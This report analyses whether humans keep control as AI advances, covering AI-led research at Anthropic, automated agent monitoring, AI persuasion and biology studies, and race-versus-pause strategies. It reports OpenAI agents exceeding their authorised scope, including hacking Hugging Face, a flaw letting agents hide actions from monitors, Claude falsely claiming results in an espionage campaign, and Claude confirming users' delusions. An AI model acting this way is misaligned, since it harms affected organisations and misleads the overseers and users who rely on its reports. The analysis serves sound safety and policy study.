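In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic counts as AI leading the work, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached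 AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures by rating itself, using internal messages and documents, so outsiders cannot yet check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic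 thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, cites research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to similar surveys.

In Sytsma's simulations, extreme economic dominance depended mostly on whether better AI speeds up its own improvement. Anthropic's figures are early evidence that it does, at least inside one company. Experts disagree about how large this effect will become. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software. It nevertheless concludes that automated AI research could become a major strategic surprise. METR says progress could speed up substantially before AI does all of the research. The people directing Claude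 could therefore stay in control of it while their company gained a growing lead over everyone else.

Most other organisations have handed over much less. According to a Census Bureau survey, fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10% did two years later. The survey now covers AI use in any part of the business, and roughly a fifth of firms report it. Firms that do use AI often give it whole tasks. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) said that three quarters of the companies that work with Claude do this. But Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. These figures don't distinguish firms that let AI make important decisions from those that use it only for routine work.

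### When does delegated work become lost control?

Delegation alone does not disempower people. Anthropic could have Claude lead all of its research without losing control of that research, as long as people could still choose the goals, judge the results and stop the work.

People still choose most of the goals. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This suggests that people can delegate work and still control it, because those who delegated most were probably also best able to check the results.

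Claude is also getting better at choosing a direction. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

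Anthropic also collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases, and that of its best model from April 2026 in 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had been poor, this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

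Judging the results is already harder. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human. People therefore see one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and rely on automated systems to pick the right ones, somewhat as Cotra's eight-year-old heir can check on one manager only by asking another.

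The low rate of blocked actions is good news only if the monitor catches most of what it should, which the rate doesn't measure. Anthropic's staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people check less carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. This supports the first explanation, although success was also judged by a Claude model.

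### Can people still stop?

In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents acted outside their authorised scope, in one case hacking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. After another incident in September, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

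Training restarted on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, disclosed further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

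These pauses are the clearest evidence that people are still in charge of the most advanced systems. OpenAI controlled the computers, and no AI prevented it from stopping. According to Help Net Security, the company accepted significant delays to research and new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Staff must now pause suspicious activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

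But the pauses were short, and a company loses little of its lead in a short pause. Anthropic estimates that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the tasks a rival's AI could complete would become only 6% longer in 11 days, but eight times as long in a year. Although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress in September, neither company has shown that it would pause long enough to fall behind.

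People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it. In October OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, which suggests it had missed many of them at the time. OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, including defence against other AI. If that happens, people's ability to stop one system will increasingly depend on whether another is aligned. A developer can also pause only the systems it runs, and it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published.

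### What people hand over in conversation

People may also give up influence in individual conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Most of its researchers worked at Anthropic or had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

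Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. The potential is severe for value judgements if the user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude, and for actions if the user hands over many personal decisions. Asking for advice is not enough, and neither is losing a skill that technology has made unnecessary, such as navigating by the stars.

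Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have this potential. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

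Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had done something they regretted, such as sending a message Claude had written. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs, and more often agreed when users asked it to confirm what they already suspected.

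To look for a trend, the researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially from about June 2025. The increase may reflect a change in who rates conversations, or a greater willingness among those users to discuss personal problems, rather than a change in Claude. Users rated these conversations higher than average, except when they showed signs of regretting what they had done. The higher ratings support Davidson's worry that companies might stop offering truthful advice because customers prefer flattery.

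The severe rates depend on how well another Claude model classified the conversations. In more than 95% of test cases, its rating was within one step of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This standard is lenient, since a model that rated every conversation mild would meet it unless the human's rating was severe.

The study also doesn't measure control over the future. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to their partner has handed over part of their own life, but no decision that shapes civilisation. A minister who followed accurate AI advice on every question, and agreed with the results, would not count as disempowered by its measure. The low rates are therefore reassuring about most individual users, but they are weak evidence about whether institutions are starting to depend on AI instead of people.

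### Attackers do not need to overtake anyone

Malicious groups can become more dangerous without gaining a larger share of power if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose a group has $1 million to spend on attacks and a society has $1 billion to spend on defence. If countering each dollar of attack takes $2,000, the society would need $2 billion, so it could not stop every attack even though it outspends the group a thousand to one. If AI made defence four times cheaper and attack no cheaper, $500 million would be enough. If AI made only attack cheaper, the group would become more dangerous on the same budget.

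Whether attackers or defenders benefit can change as AI improves. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find the same share of them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. On average, the attacker has 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10% of them, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds 90%.

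| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help the defender. But if each side found 90 of 100 flaws and the defender had time to fix only half of those it found, the attacker could use about 50 flaws instead of 9.

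This problem has already appeared. In the first weeks of a defensive project, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic reports that fixing them quickly enough has become harder than finding them. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. AI that finds flaws can therefore help defenders a great deal if people install the fixes before attackers find the same flaws.

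Attackers' tools are improving as well. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. Progress in 2026 has been faster. These tests take place in a controlled setting, so they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed against defenders who also use AI.

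An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gives a better idea of real attacks. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained information that it had not, so the attackers had to check its results. They delegated work but kept control of it, much as Anthropic's own engineers do.

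The campaign is evidence that AI can help a group that probably already had skilled hackers carry out attacks with fewer resources. It is weaker evidence that AI can turn amateurs into dangerous attackers. Defenders benefited too, because Anthropic used Claude to analyse the attack and could close the accounts involved. Anthropic could not have cut off the group's access if the group had run a model with published weights on its own computers.

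### Can AI turn novices into virologists?

A lack of practical skill has long limited what small groups can do with biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI removes this limit. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group received any training in the tasks.

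Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that scientists use in gene therapy. The trial found no clear difference between the groups, but so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

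Partial results were more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. A combined analysis suggests that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, although anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times is plausible. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people how to handle cells.

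The trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. It is much less informative about the present, because models have improved a great deal since then and people have had more practice with them. The trial also left out some obstacles a malicious group would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a group with one trained biologist might get more out of AI than a beginner, because an expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer.

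A success rate of about 5% would ruin most companies, but it could be enough for a malicious group, which may need to succeed only once. AI can help defenders design vaccines and treatments, but defenders still have to test, manufacture and distribute them.

### AI that persuades better than experts

Persuasion is a more direct route to control over the future, because it can change how people vote and what they ask of their governments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI or a human. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a British political issue, such as a policy change. Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how far people's opinions had moved, compared with those of people who had chatted about something else.

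| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

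The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

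In the fourth experiment, people received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, more than three times as much as professional canvassers, who raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI kept a small advantage, but one conversation is unlikely to change many votes a year later. Repeated conversations might do more. It may also be hard to get unpaid people to talk politics with an AI for 14 minutes, the typical length of a conversation in the first experiment.

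Whether malicious actors gain from this depends on who else has the same tools. A small charity could use AI to compete with a rich opponent, and a fraudster or a foreign government could use it to reach far more people than they could with human staff. AI could also leave voters better informed, although the accuracy of its claims varied widely between models. If everyone has equally persuasive AI, rival campaigns may largely cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying it could still gain influence, because they would decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

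## Race, slow down or share: would each response keep humans in control?

The growth argument implies that the way to keep control is to gain power faster than any rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for doing this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its allies to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) well ahead of China.

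### Racing for a lead

Aschenbrenner compares the likely military effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition fought Iraq with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The two armies were about the same size, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The war killed 292 people on the coalition's side and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could pack a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He expects this to hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines.

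He also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous point to check that its AI was under control, but a country two months ahead could not. He considers a treaty "fanciful", because each side would fear that the other was about to break it and reach superintelligence first. He thinks the United States should get ahead and then impose safety rules on everyone else, much as it built the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

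Aschenbrenner therefore accepts that control depends on share of power, and he treats a gain for China as a loss for democracies. His safety argument depends on how long America's lead is. The Microsoft report quoted earlier put China's best models less than 11 months behind America's in late 2025. Aschenbrenner also warns that China could easily steal the leading companies' methods. If it did, faster American progress would speed up China's too.

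A rival that believed his forecast would also have the declining side's reason to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn this danger into deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that might let a rival dominate. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi explains that this might delay superintelligence until the world is ready, if states can detect and deter such projects. He is unsure whether preparing cyberattacks on data centres would do more good than harm. Credible threats would prevent any country from racing to dominance, but without them the country that was behind might have to choose between submission and war.

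### When precautions cost speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how a race to build AI affects safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so if e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

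Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know this. If the stronger team chose complete safety, its score would be 0.5, and the weaker team could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. The stronger team can prevent this only by reducing its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that the weaker team could not get ahead even by taking no precautions. The stronger team then wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, the stronger team could choose a safety level of 0.6, because its rival would be less desperate to win.

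The table gives the overall chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because teams can use it to judge when a risk is likely to help them. A team has a reason to take more risk if it knows it is weak, or to skimp on safety if it knows its rival is close behind. But more knowledge can also lower the danger. If µ is 0.5 and the enmity between two teams is only 0.2, the chance of disaster is 72% when each team knows only its own capability and 35% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

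The model supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, since a leader with a known advantage can take more safety precautions as its lead grows. But a campaign to beat China would probably increase enmity, and several companies racing on the American side would count as several teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. Their model is too simple to estimate real probabilities, because each team makes one choice and cannot inspect a rival or make a deal.

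It also assumes that a team whose AI works gets what it wanted. Winning the race would be worth little if the winner could not control its AI.

### Refusing to build superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that advanced AI will "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". *Control Inversion*, which the institute published in November 2025, develops the claim. A tool gives power to whoever uses it, but he expects AI to do this less and less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. If he is right, the race to build superintelligence would determine only which country released an uncontrollable power into the world.

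Aguirre sets a demanding standard for control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of their company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025) describes how even well-meaning staff find ways to work around someone so rarely available. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive, although his company is trying to build very powerful AI.

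The analogy is strong evidence that people could not approve each of a superintelligence's decisions. It is weaker evidence that they would lose all influence, because shareholders meet once a year and still get much of what they want from companies that share their aims. Aguirre would answer that this is alignment, not control. His argument is meant to hold even for a perfectly aligned system, because such a system might treat people well but would still make the decisions itself. He therefore would not count an aligned AI's power as human power, as this report has done so far. The distinction matters to anyone who wants humans to make the decisions, though it may not matter to people who care mainly about outcomes.

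A race could end in four ways, according to *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The racers could agree to stop or be made to, one could win and stop the rest, they could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre thinks that trying to win would probably provoke a war, and that if several reached superintelligence together, either AI would end up in charge or hostile states would each control a superintelligence. This leaves stopping as the only good outcome.

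He would prohibit only systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. Governments would track the computing power that developers use, cap it by law and through security features in the chips, and hold developers strictly liable for harm done by the most dangerous systems. The pause he wants has considerable public support. The Future of Life Institute reported in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) that by November 2025 more than 120,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

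A cap on computing power would weaken as AI research improved. Suppose a government sets the cap at a hundredth of what superintelligence would need, and better methods cut that need by two thirds each year. After just over four years, a developer could build superintelligence without exceeding the cap. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, or restrict research as well as hardware. Refusing to build superintelligence could also fail, because a single country that thinks Aguirre is wrong can go ahead without the others.

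### Slowing down together

Several of the people leading the race have asked for help to slow it. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* points out that the letter asks for the ability to slow research, not for a pause, and that the signatories disagree about much else.

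No company or country wants to slow down alone, according to a passage of the letter that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Whether that comparison is right depends partly on the answer to Aguirre's question. Suppose each of two evenly matched governments values controlling superintelligence at 100, the present situation at 60, a world controlled by its rival at 10, and a world where humans have lost control at 0.

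| Chance that the winner controls its AI | Both hold back | One races alone (value to the racer) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 27.5 |

If the winner is 90% likely to keep control, each government does best by racing while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement needs penalties. If the chance is only 50%, racing alone is worse than holding back together, so neither government has a reason to cheat. Each would still race if it expected the other to, because holding back alone would be worth only 5 and racing too would be worth 27.5. An agreement then depends more on reassuring each government that the other will hold back than on penalties. With these values the change comes at 60%, so research that persuaded both governments that the chance was below that would make an agreement much easier to keep, but it would not help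 if one of them remained confident.

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators can find out what a company is doing, but they cannot make it slow down. The state legislators behind three American AI safety laws had already asked for more in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, which called on all the leading companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work.

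Other proposals would last much longer. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. Because neither country trusts the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for.

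Chips are easier to inspect than training methods. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs a lot of electricity, but a better training method can be sent in an email. Past treaties show how much inspection matters. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for nearly two decades afterwards. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years. The missile treaty is a better precedent than the climate treaties Aschenbrenner uses to show that agreement is unlikely, although missiles are much easier to count than research projects.

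Inspectors would also have to catch cheating sooner as AI research sped up. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a country that cheats for two months before anyone notices will have AI that can complete tasks about 40% longer. If automation made its research ten times faster, those two months would bring 20 months of progress, and the tasks would be 32 times as long. Aschenbrenner's objection that cheating is too easy therefore applies more strongly to an agreement made after AI does most of the research than to one made before.

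Inspection could even do harm if nothing limited the race, because each side would learn how close its rival was. Armstrong and colleagues report results suggesting that this knowledge can lead teams to take more risks, but they also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but neither country had agreed to limits or inspections. Trump said the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Companies would have trouble enforcing a slowdown without governments,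 and agreeing with competitors to hold back products might break competition law.

Even a successful slowdown mostly delays the point when AI systems catch up with humans. In the earlier growth example, halving the systems' growth rate delayed it by about 22 years. Humans would keep control after that point only if they had used the extra time to solve alignment or to find another way to grow or defend themselves.

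### Making people stronger

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather speed up some technologies than slow them all down. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he argues for defensive acceleration ("d/acc"), which favours technology that helps people protect themselves without handing power to a central authority. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that remove viruses from rooms, secure software, and systems that let social network users correct false claims. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

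This approach accepts that rivals may become stronger but makes it harder for them to use that power to control others. If defence becomes cheap enough, a society can stop attacks that it could not afford to stop before. A defence such as an air filter is also useful whoever is ahead in the race and whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, so people can support it even if they disagree about those questions.

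Defensive technology works best against malicious groups. It does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, since an air filter, for example, can't stop a worker from losing their job. Some defensive technologies could also be used against humans. Secure software could protect hospitals from hackers, but it could also protect an AI system that had escaped from its developer.

Buterin does not think ordinary defence would be enough against superintelligence. He expects someone to build AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government watches every small group with a computer. People operating such AI by hand could not keep up, so he suggests connecting human minds to it more directly, first through implants that link the brain to a computer and perhaps eventually by copying minds onto computers. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for founding Neuralink, which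 makes brain implants.

An implant would save the time people spend typing and reading, but the speed of human thought may be the bigger limit. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, playing video games and solving puzzles. If that is right, the human would be the slowest part of the combined system even with a faster connection. In chess, teams of humans and computers could beat the best programs playing alone in the mid-2000s, but programs have improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing. If the human in a merged system likewise slowed it down and added little, competitors would have a reason to remove the human, just as companies have a reason to stop waiting for a person to approve every decision.

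Biological enhancement would be slower still. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points. Even if such predictions were accurate, the first children would need two decades to grow up. Copied minds might keep pace with AI because they could run on faster hardware, but nobody knows how to make one. To stay competitive, their owners might also have to change them so much that it would be unclear whether humans had kept control.

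In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin added a way to gain time in an emergency. AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover all chips or none. Governments could use this to cut the world's AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. No country could keep its own chips running while switching off a rival's, which would remove one of the main reasons to distrust a pause. The plan would fail if countries secretly built chips that worked without approval, or if the approving bodies abused their position.

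### Sharing a much larger total

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, denies that the parties have to struggle over a fixed total. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that advanced technology could increase resources so much that almost everyone would be far better off under a broad agreement than they are now. Taking everything would then bring little extra benefit compared with the risk of fighting for it.

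His argument depends on diminishing returns: each extra unit of wealth matters less to someone who already has a lot. Suppose two sides each have 50 units and value every tenfold increase equally. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 units and the loser is left with 5. A side then gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 77%. Now suppose the total would grow a thousandfold if the sides cooperated or if one of them won. Cooperating would give each side 50,000 units, winning would give 100,000, and losing would still leave 5. A side then gains from fighting only if its chance of winning is above 93%, because it would be risking a thousandfold gain to double its share.

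This works only for parties with strongly diminishing returns to resources. If a side values 100,000 units exactly twice as much as 50,000, it prefers fighting for everything to an even split whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, however large the total becomes. Most people seem to have strongly diminishing returns to personal wealth, but a government that wants security from its rival may not, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has none.

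Growth alone also does not make promises credible. As the two-pies example showed, the declining side may still attack if growth also arms its rival. Drexler's agreement therefore needs a way to stop the faster-growing side from taking everything later. Inspections, shared control of key technologies, or the kind of legal bargain that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems might provide one. Sharing resources would not necessarily mean sharing decisions either, as in Bales's example of AI systems that settle the galaxy and leave Earth to humans.

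### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked about half of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to about 16%.

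Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from humans being unable to control advanced AI. Their median was 10% and their mean about 19%. The two groups' estimates cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Wording had an even larger effect on the survey's answers about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116.

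The low response rate adds uncertainty, because people who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought it was that humans would survive but lose control. Respondents weren't asked whether humans' control depends on their share of power.

The survey is good evidence that many people who build AI do not consider permanent human disempowerment far-fetched, but it is a poor guide to how likely that outcome is. Machine learning researchers know more than most people about how AI systems work, but whether humans stay in control also depends on how states bargain, how economies grow and what governments do when they no longer need workers, which few of the respondents study.
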